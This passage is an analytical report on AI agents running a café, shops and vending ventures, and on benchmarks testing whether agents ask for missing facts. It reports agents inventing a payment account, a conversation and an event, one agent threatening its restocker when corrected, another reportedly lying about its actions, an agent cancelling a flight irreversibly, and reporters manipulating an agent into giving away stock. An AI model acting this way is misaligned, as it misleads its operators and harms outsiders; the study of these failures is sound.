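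Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 in the second (76.7%). Those asked to share with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, and more control over how others interpreted it. Five of them mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. They also cared more about getting credit and about being able to correct or withdraw their material later.

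Most people still agreed to share with AI, and because the groups were so small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The participants were office workers doing a paid exercise, so they could refuse without upsetting an employer. At work, refusing might be harder, but sharing would also have more serious consequences.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) found similar evidence in a larger survey, reported in *Labor as Capital*. They showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that companies can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. Among people who had useful work information in places such as personal email or chats, those given this explanation were about 6% less willing to share that information with their employer. The effect is modest and is based on what people said they would do. More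 than 80% of those surveyed also said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that went beyond their company's documents and training, which suggests that workers have a lot they could withhold.

When asked about remedies, 70% of the informed group supported a right for each worker to sell their own data. Cullen and colleagues argue that this could backfire. If two drivers know the same district equally well and the company needs only one set of records, neither can hold out for a high price because the other might sell, and one sale makes both easier to replace. In their model, workers do better if they own the data together, because the company then has to bargain with all of them or get nothing. Both sides end up better off than without the AI, although the model ignores disagreements among the workers.

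## A café and a shop run by AI agents

Unlike a routing program, an AI agent can get local knowledge by sending a worker a message and reading the reply. Since 2025, Andon Labs, the startup behind the Stockholm café, has put agents in charge of small businesses where people on site could write back. The agents still made mistakes that anyone in the room could have prevented, and some of the mistakes continued after people explained them.

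### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to deal with the Anthropic staff who were its customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without making this second role clear to the agent.

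The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, Claudius quoted prices without doing research and sold cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also made up a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no Sarah worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

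Claudius sometimes ignored local facts that people gave it, or acted on them only briefly. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. None of its tools could have shown it the fridge, but a customer told it, and it carried on as before. Another employee asked why it gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

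Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone wanted a brand of chocolate milk, and it took up a customer's idea of selling unusual items by pre-order. But other agents also had trouble making money. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and it acknowledged in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in.

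The shop at Anthropic did better in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a move to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and new tools. The stock list now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a customer-records system tracked customers, suppliers and orders. Claudius could compare suppliers in a web browser, collect payment before ordering, and set itself reminders. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the answers were realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

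Nobody can tell from this how much each tool contributed, because the models and instructions also changed and customers had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, which probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A second opinion is more useful from someone who knows something different. When both agents were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal.

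The tools mostly gave Claudius facts that a computer already held or could find online, such as what Claudius had paid for a cube. It still depended on people for facts like the free drinks in the next fridge, and people were not always reliable. One employee claimed that his or her whole part of the company had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this without evidence, then announced that a member of staff had won the job of chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that believed every message would have learned about the stove in Stockholm sooner, but people could also have tricked it into giving away stock.

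### What Mona can see and do

The café in Stockholm gave its agent, Mona, far more to manage than a fridge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started work in the Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). It checks its tasks and email roughly every half hour. It sends the baristas instructions on Slack, and people in the café can talk to it through a phone on the wall. A live counter displays the profit.

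WTOP reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Andon Labs also told it to ask for new tools if it needed them. An agent can follow these instructions perfectly and never ask what is in the kitchen, because a manager that never cooks does not think of a missing stove as a missing tool. Tests of whether AI agents ask for missing facts have measured this weakness.

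Mona therefore depends heavily on the baristas for information about what happens in the café. They can write to it, but their messages convey limited information and the channel sometimes fails. When a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the phone to Mona did not work and a barista had to relay the questions. The baristas also have coffee to make, and reporting a problem such as spoiled milk takes longer than it would if the manager were in the room.

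Mona handled much of the work of opening the café well, including the electricity, permits and wholesale accounts. It also advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and Fortune reports that it screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. These jobs consist largely of forms, emails and calls, and the other party usually asks for whatever is missing. For example, an electricity company will not open an account without an address. But a wholesaler will deliver eggs without checking whether the café can cook them.

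### Eggs, tomatoes and bread

Staff had to correct Mona twice about how to cook the café's 120 eggs. After they said that there was no stove, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison 2026, quoting the company's own account). Mona still lacked the information about what the oven would do to an egg in its shell. A barista who had reported only the missing stove might have assumed that the problem was solved.

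Mona bought the tinned tomatoes because fresh ones were spoiling too quickly. Tins keep for years, but tinned tomatoes are no use in a fresh sandwich. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff.

Landymore reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then paid for expensive emergency deliveries from a grocery service. One came at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. Mona also placed ten separate orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Nextgov/FCW also reports forgotten buns and a delivery that arrived at a locked door.

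The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the Hall of Shame. The shelf is a good record of what went wrong, kept by the people who knew best, but it does little to inform Mona unless somebody also types out what is on it.

Mona invented other things besides the street sketch for the seating permit. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports that it also warned a barista about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. A barista can doubt such a message, but someone has to decide whether to prepare for 150 guests, and only Mona has the calendar.

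By the second week of May the café had taken more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. An Associated Press report carried by PBS says that much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. Those sales work out at more than $225 a day. At November's usual level of fewer than ten purchases a day, customers would have to spend over $22 each to match that. Tuutti reports that on many days the bill for Mona's tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for language models, equals or exceeds the café's revenue. The café would therefore lose money on those days, since it also has to pay for coffee and staff.

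### Luna's shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and told its agent Luna to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. SFist (2026) reports that the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened the shop in April but had mistakenly scheduled no staff for opening day.

*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, describes how Luna handles suppliers, prices, stock, shifts, the website and social media mostly without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals for art, and changes to the staff's shifts. It turns to a group it calls the Board when a tool breaks, it lacks a capability or it is unsure about strategy.

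Luna would notice all of these problems. They don't cover a missing stove, because the agent ordering the eggs has working tools and no doubts about the order. They also wouldn't have covered an empty shop on opening day until the first customer tried to get in.

Luna has had some view of the shop floor through camera stills, and it wrote a rule about phones after looking at them. Stills show things that a worker might never report, but a still of someone holding a phone does not show whether that person is watching videos or answering a message about a delivery, which the colleague at the next counter usually knows.

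The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) says that Luna watched employees, lied about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. A machine wrote this summary and the OECD does not present it as its own view, so it is weak evidence for anything that no other source confirms.

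Luna was once offline when a customer wanted to pay, and the worker could not take the payment. A photograph published in December by KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows how this could happen. The tablet on the counter displays instructions for customers to press a button, call Luna and check out their items. The worker was there and knew everything needed for the sale, but the shop had provided no way to complete it without the agent. An ordinary card reader behind the counter would have solved the problem.

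### The dismissal

In August 2026 Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human.

People prompted Luna before it recommended the dismissal. Luna had written the attendance policy but then forgot it, and people had to tell it to look it up, according to The Next Web. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to compare the attendance records with the shop's rules. Luna proposed a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance. MENA Startup Digest is not a strong source, but Pirate Wires, whose reporters visited the shop and spoke to one of the remaining employees, also found that Luna acted only after people had prompted it.

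So it is hard to say whose decision this was. Anthropic suspected that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training to be helpful had made it too accommodating. Luna runs on a model from the same family, and it could have taken a second round of guidance from its employer as a hint about which answer the employer wanted. A cleaner test would have given Luna the records and the policy, with no further guidance.

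Luna needed only a spreadsheet to see that the worker was late for about three-quarters of their shifts, but local knowledge would help explain why. For example, a worker whose bus reaches Cow Hollow ten minutes after the shift begins may need a different shift, and a colleague might know this even if it isn't on the timesheet. According to the company, the worker received repeated warnings and extra training before being dismissed, which gave them some chance to explain.

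Andon Labs said that a human manager would probably have reached the same decision sooner, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. That is plausible, since most managers would notice after the fifth or sixth late arrival. But it only partly defends Luna, whose decision was delayed in part because it had lost track of its own rule. The same article quotes other workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". People who feel that way may be less inclined to tell the manager what it has missed, though their reaction does not show that the dismissal was wrong.

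### Sorting the errors

The agents' mistakes have different causes and call for different repairs.

| Cause | Examples | What might have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| Could not see | Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Claudius priced a drink that was free in the next fridge. | A list of equipment, a photograph or a question to staff |
| Forgot | Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. Luna lost track of its attendance policy. | A log or a file, and a step that makes the agent open it |
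| Invented | Mona drew an unseen street and announced an event for 150 people. Claudius made up a payment account. | A check against a photograph, a booking or the bank details |
| Judged badly | Mona bought tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Claudius let a $100 offer for a $15 drink go by. | A more capable model, or approval of unusual orders by someone who knows the menu |

Classifying an agent's error requires knowing what information the agent had received. If a fact never reached the agent, the agent could not see it. If the fact had reached the agent but had dropped out of its working text, or was in a file it did not open, the agent forgot. If the fact was in its working text and the agent still chose badly, it made an error of judgement. Invention is easier to spot, because the agent states something that no message or record supports.

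A single mistake can involve several of these. Mona could not see the street it had to sketch for the permit. A person in the same position would have asked a barista for a photograph or left the box empty, but Mona made something up. With the Coke Zero, Claudius at first lacked a fact it could not see, and once the customer had told it, the mistake became one of judgement. The high-speed oven is somewhere in between, because many people who have never stood in a café kitchen know what happens to an egg in a microwave, and a language model's training data includes plenty about it.

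Other cases are harder to classify. SFist reports that Luna forgot to schedule staff for opening day, but Luna may never have thought of it, which would be a failure of planning. When the delivery came to a locked door, Mona may not have known when the door would be open, or it may have known and picked the wrong time. The attempt to hire in Afghanistan and the failed payment fit none of the four categories, because the tools went wrong and more knowledge would not have helped.

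The table also doesn't show how common each cause is. Andon Labs and reporters picked these stories because they are funny or alarming, so routine errors, such as ordering 10% too much milk every week, are likely to be left out.

### How much does limited memory explain?

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, attributed many of the odd orders to Mona's limited context window, from which old orders eventually drop out.

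If the window holds *W* tokens and each check of tasks and email adds *c* tokens, the agent can look back over *W*/*c* checks. Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is 200,000 and *c* is 4,000. The window then covers 50 checks. At one check every half hour, this is 25 hours, so an order placed at nine on Monday morning has dropped out of the window by ten on Tuesday. If Mona works through the night, the 48 hours in which it placed ten orders for disposables contained about 96 checks. An agent that can no longer see its last order will reasonably order more cups when it finds a message that they are low.

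Forgetting can therefore explain repeated orders. It may also explain some of the bread mistakes, if Mona had noted the wholesaler's deadline and then lost the note. The 6,000 napkins might also be the result of forgetting, if Mona placed six orders of 1,000 that each looked reasonable by itself. Or they might be a single order by an agent with no idea how many napkins a small café uses. The invoices would show how many orders Mona placed.

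Limited memory does not account for the eggs, the tomatoes or the sketch of the street, although Petersson's explanation covered the tomatoes too.

Even when an agent really does forget, a longer context window would help less than one might expect. The full history of Claudius's shop was already too long for its window, so Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes. But notes help only if the agent writes them and later thinks to read them. Luna's attendance policy, for example, was in writing the whole time. Anthropic addressed this problem in the second phase by forcing checks, so Claudius no longer had to remember to look things up.

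### When a correction worked

Employees often corrected the agents, and the results varied with the kind of correction. The agents usually backed down immediately when someone told them they were about to do something forbidden. Seymour Cash dropped the onion contract. After hearing about shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It backed down when a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire people and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

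Corrections worked less well when they were meant to change a habit. The discounts, for example, returned within days. Giving up discounts means refusing many customers, each with a friendly reason, whereas stopping one contract takes a single decision. Anthropic got further by changing Claudius's instructions, which the agent reads every time, than its employees had by arguing with it.

Café staff tended to correct Mona too late. They mentioned the stove when the eggs were already on order or in the building. Nobody had asked them beforehand, and they couldn't object to orders they didn't know about. A list of the next day's orders, sent to Slack an hour before the wholesaler's deadline, would have let them object, but it would also have added to the messages Mona was already sending them outside working hours.

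Sometimes the workers could act without the agent's agreement. When the bread did not come, the baristas took the sandwiches off the menu. The worker in San Francisco who could not take payment had no such freedom, and telling Luna would not have helped while it was offline. In the dismissal, the people who spoke up had authority, and Luna looked up its policy because its employer told it to. It is unclear whether Luna would have done the same for a colleague tired of covering for the late worker, and knowing that would reveal more about the shop than the dismissal does.

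### People who never agreed to take part

The staff knew whom they would be working for, but Willison objects that the experiments take up the time of outsiders who had no say, such as the police officers who received the sketch and the suppliers who got emails headed "EMERGENCY".

Human café owners also submit bad drawings and change their orders at the last minute, and suppliers charge them for unwanted deliveries too. But a person who has to write ten orders in two days gets tired of it and starts to wonder why. An agent can write the tenth as easily as the first, and somebody else has to read it. An experimenter could avoid much of this by having an employee review anything sent to a public authority, provided the employee knows the street or goes outside to look.

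Andon Labs' safeguards, such as guaranteed pay and the human review of the dismissal, mostly protect its workers. When it opened the San Francisco shop, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "for now". In Project Vend, Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. The café's agent placed its own orders, and any human check on them did not stop it from buying 3,000 gloves.

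An approval step would also have needed the right approver. Someone at Andon Labs' office might well have approved 120 eggs on a café's shopping list, but a barista would have seen that the order made no sense.

Customers are less well covered. InternetUA quotes an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asking who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning. The section on workers' power to stop or contest a system's decisions discusses employment law.

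### Trusting a company's own demonstration

Most of what is known about Mona and Luna comes from Andon Labs, which chose which stories to publish. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the startup. The criticism has some merit, since each odd purchase brings the company more coverage. But a company that wanted only to advertise its agents would be unlikely to publicise the exploding eggs, and Andon Labs was frank about the missing profits in its August 2025 report. The stories are probably true, but they leave out the routine orders that went through without trouble, and Andon Labs and the journalists may have omitted more.

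Press reports differ even about how well the café did. PYMNTS reported in its headline that business had boomed, while the headline on Landymore's article was that the agent was driving the café out of business. On 3 November, InternetUA repeated the spring figures for sales and cash without giving their date. Nine days later, Tuutti described the café as having hardly any customers.

Visits by outsiders support the gloomier view. In September a reporter for the local news site SFGate went to the San Francisco shop and, according to Slashdot's headline, found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast. This doesn't show that trade was poor because the agent lacked local knowledge. A shop that sells greeting cards and tinned seafood on an expensive street might struggle under any manager, and Andon Labs did not open a second one with a human manager for comparison.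 Some customers in the first weeks may also have come out of curiosity about the AI and had no reason to return.

The models have also changed. The unstaffed opening in April and the dismissal in August happened under Sonnet 4.6, but by 2 December the tablet in the San Francisco shop showed Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna. A more capable model should make fewer errors of judgement and may be better at keeping and consulting its notes.

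## Tests of whether AI agents ask for missing facts

The café's agent could message the baristas at any hour, yet it ordered eggs without asking how they would cook the eggs. We can't tell from stories like this how often agents fail to ask. To measure that, researchers withhold facts from an agent and give them to someone the agent can question. They then compare the agent's work with its work when it has every fact from the start.

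The test most like managing a workplace is Ask2Decide, which Tang, Fan and colleagues introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026). Its 43 planning tasks include scheduling drivers, assigning nurses and routing deliveries.

### A fact that matters and its twin

In each task, the agent gets a short request and a set of records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has several notes on facts that are missing from the records or recorded wrongly. The agent can question the operator, who may send at most 15 messages, and can use a solver to plan. The agent is told that its first plan will count, so it should ask before planning. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it up to twice.

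The operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as a vehicle or a nurse. Without this rule, an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and collect every note at once.

One task is to plan door-to-door rides for two vehicles with the shortest total distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40, but a note changes this to 10:00 for today. Another note requires vehicle 2 to be back by 10:40. The two notes sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a note like the second a twin.

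A solver calculates how much each fact matters. It gives the best possible plan a loss of 0 and a plan that nobody could carry out a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The cost of not knowing a fact, called its regret, is:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the records are right, loss if the hidden fact is true)

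For the 10:00 deadline, an agent that has only the records has a regret of 0.353. For example, suppose the shortest plan that fits the records covers 100 km, and the shortest one that also gets vehicle 1 back by 10:00 covers 135.3 km. An agent that follows the 100 km plan loses everything if the deadline is real. The longer plan works either way, but it is 35.3% longer than necessary if the deadline doesn't apply, and an agent can't guarantee a smaller loss without asking. For the twin, the same plan is best in both cases, so the regret is zero.

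The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The regret for the 10:00 deadline falls to 0.007 once the agent has all the other notes, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from zero by itself to 0.141. Bad news is not always worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, while the true price of maltose does change it.

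### What four models found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, with a simulated operator.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Facts that mattered: share uncovered | Twins: share uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
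| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the same models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were infeasible, so they could usually solve the problem once they knew what it was. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 without them.

The most important result is the small difference between the last two columns. An agent that asks at random, or about everything, will uncover facts that matter and their twins at the same rate, while one that works out which facts could disrupt its plan will uncover many more of the facts that matter. For the three models that asked regularly, the difference was only 5 to 11 percentage points, so most of what they learned came from asking broadly.

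Asking broadly can work when there are only a handful of notes. Imagine a depot with 400 facts of this sort, four of which change today's plan, and an agent that can uncover 15 of them. If it favoured the important ones only as much as GPT-6.1 Sol did, 52 to 41, it would uncover on average:

15 × (4 × 52) / (4 × 52 + 396 × 41) ≈ 0.2 of the four

That is about one important fact every five days. The test gives this worry some support. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions (11.2 per task) but uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Gemini and DeepSeek also did slightly better on the twins.

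With 43 tasks, the estimates are rough, and the true preference for important facts could be much stronger or close to zero. The comparison with twins is also slightly unfair, because the solver labels an answer as harmless, but the agent has to choose a question before it hears the answer. It cannot know that vehicle 2's deadline is 10:40 and not 9:15, and a 9:15 deadline might have changed the plan. Even a perfect planner would uncover some twins. But this does not explain why GPT-6.1 Sol missed 48% of the facts that mattered. It asked an average of 8.2 questions per task, although the operator could send up to 15 messages.

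### How people answer, and how they correct

Many companies expect workers to catch what the system misses. To see how people do this, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. The participants were not experts in these trades, so an app gave them the notes and could show them whether each plan would work.

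People wrote short replies, averaging 24 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model playing the same role left the fact out 7% of the time. The researchers then built a simulated operator that copies people's habits, and it left the fact out 48% of the time.

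A bare "that won't work" stops one bad plan but doesn't correct the records, so the agent may repeat the mistake. A system that relies on corrections must therefore ask what is wrong after a rejection and save the answer. Workers also need to see the plan while there is still time to revise it. With human operators, about a third of first plans were infeasible but fewer than 8% of final ones were, so the agent usually recovered despite the terse replies. It can't recover this way if the dispatcher sees the plan only after the vans have left. On the 17 larger tasks in the main test, however, revisions did little, and all four models' final plans still lost 0.77 or more on average.

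People were also terse in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The study had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They also gave fewer details at once and complained more readily. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. A company that tests its agent on simulated staff may therefore overestimate how well it will work with real staff.

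The direction of the bias can vary. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult shopping tasks and worse on the hardest ones. With real users in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a managing agent has the same weakness, it will learn less from what some workers tell it, however much they know.

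When an assistant asks questions, people can also become less careful about checking its recommendations. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant's help. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations broke a requirement the participants had in front of them. For example, one meant waiting two weeks for a smart lock that had to be installed within a week.

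People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the error concerned a topic they had been asked about and 43% when it did not. Someone who sees in the plan that they will fit the lock themselves, as they just told the assistant, may not notice the delivery date. The participants were choosing earbuds and flats for a small payment, and a nurse checking her own roster has more reason to read closely. Even so, an agent that asks a worker two good questions should not treat the worker's later approval as an independent check.

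### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on more technical office work. Specialists put three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that models could already do well. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing. For example, a question about "quick pit stops" in racing doesn't define how many seconds count as quick. In 36%, the request is ambiguous, such as one about the Middle East, because people disagree about which countries belong to it. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California that names schools in the south.

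The agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with a list of the gaps and returns either the missing answer or the words "irrelevant question". Reviewers rejected gaps that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. Most of the gaps become visible only after the work has begun. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the written tasks.

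A score called Ask-F1 penalises both silence and pestering. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a gap. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a task with five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of the gaps has a recall of 80%, but only four of its questions were useful, so its precision is 8%. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

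| Questions | Gaps found, out of five | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had complete information. When they had to decide when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The GPT models rarely asked and instead relied on wrong assumptions. Claude more often recognised that it was stuck, but sometimes submitted an answer anyway.

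Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found. On tasks it had not seen, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its work on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing gaps. Each kind of work had only 30 test tasks, though, and the penalty for useless questions was small. In a task with four gaps, finding one earned 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, which outweighed the penalty for five useless questions. A larger penalty might suit workplaces where the people answering are busy.

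### Newer models

Models have become much better at this test since April. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These scores are not strictly comparable with those in the paper, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard and had 24% in the paper. But the best models' gain is far larger than that difference of 14 percentage points.

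The leaderboard also includes the four models from Ask2Decide. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 62%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 61%, GLM-5.3 Flash 56% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41%. GLM's score is surprising because the model asked almost no questions in Ask2Decide. An agent can hardly pass a HiL-Bench task without asking, so GLM must have asked many useful questions on that benchmark.

The most likely explanation is that the gaps in HiL-Bench stop the agent from continuing. An agent cannot search for quick pit stops until it knows how many seconds count as quick, and its instructions tell it to ask a person when it cannot resolve something. In Ask2Decide's ride-planning task, the records already give a return time for vehicle 1, and the solver runs without an error even if that time is out of date. Nearly half of the hidden facts in Ask2Decide change a value that the agent already has. An agent can learn to ask when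 it is blocked and still trust an outdated record. This explanation remains a guess because the two tests differ in other ways. Ask2Decide has also not reported results for Muse Wonder or Fable 5.2.

### Knowing when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop to ask or refuse when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change to the second that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent gets credit only if it does the first task and holds back on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts with probability *p* whatever the task passes a pair with probability *p* × (1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

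Seventeen models took the test, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 just behind. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of the time. Being good at the work did not make a model better at holding back. The newest models tested date from the spring of 2026, and current ones would probably do better, judging by the gains on HiL-Bench since then.

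Agents noticed a missing or broken tool more reliably than missing information. They did worst when sources conflicted, passing 28% of those pairs. In one example, a file gave its version as 2024 while the register gave 2025. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. Better local knowledge would not have prevented those failures. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before finding that they could not book the replacement.

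An agent that fails to ask about a rule may still finish the task, which makes the failure easy to miss. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on tasks with unclear or unstated rules about what the agent may do. The agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with clear rules, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions these agents did ask would have prevented few of the violations. Workplace customs are often unstated rules, and a manager who checks only whether the roster is complete will not see that it broke one.

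An agent can also reach the right answer by luck. *EgoUseBench* (2026) had four models choose items on websites, in tasks designed so that the agent would need to ask a question. Reviewers examined the 78 runs that ended with the right item. In 69 of them, the agent had chosen while the request could still have meant at least two different things. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three runs.

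### How far written tasks stand in for a workplace

These tests cover the part of local knowledge that can be stated in a sentence. Every missing fact in HiL-Bench must have one exact answer, which rules out a baker's sense of the dough or how often a supplier will do a favour. The agents can also always ask someone who knows the answer and has nothing to lose by giving it. In a real warehouse, however, an agent might ask the shift leader about a door that only the night cleaner knows is jammed.

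Participants in Ask2Decide had their notes on the screen, whereas a real dispatcher has to remember the 10:00 deadline while answering the phone. Every Ask2Decide task also contains something to find. In a real depot, there is nothing to find on many mornings, and an agent that asks eight questions on each of them will soon get careless answers. The paired tasks in AgentAbstain are more realistic here because half of them need no question.

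In other ways, the tests are harder than real work. An agent in a depot sees the same vehicles every day and could learn that vehicle 1 often has to be back early. It could also ask an open question, such as "is anything different today?", which Ask2Decide forbids. A dispatcher would probably mention the 10:00 deadline in reply, but she might leave out the 25-minute limit on rides because it applies every day and she assumes everybody knows it.

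## Testing whether staff know something the system does not

Ask2Decide hid the missing facts deliberately, so somebody was known to have them. A company with a log of overrides doesn't know whether its staff have information the system lacks. A driver who predicts that nobody will be home at an address may have heard it from a neighbour, but she may also be guessing or repeating what the delivery records already show. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test that looks in past records for signs that experts' predictions draw on information the system lacks. The experts don't have to explain anything, so the test also works for tacit knowledge.

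### The hypothesis

As before, X is everything the system has to go on, U is the worker's private information and Y is the outcome. Let Ŷ be the expert's prediction of Y. The test starts by assuming that the expert adds nothing. Among cases that look the same to the system, the prediction then tells us nothing more about the outcome:

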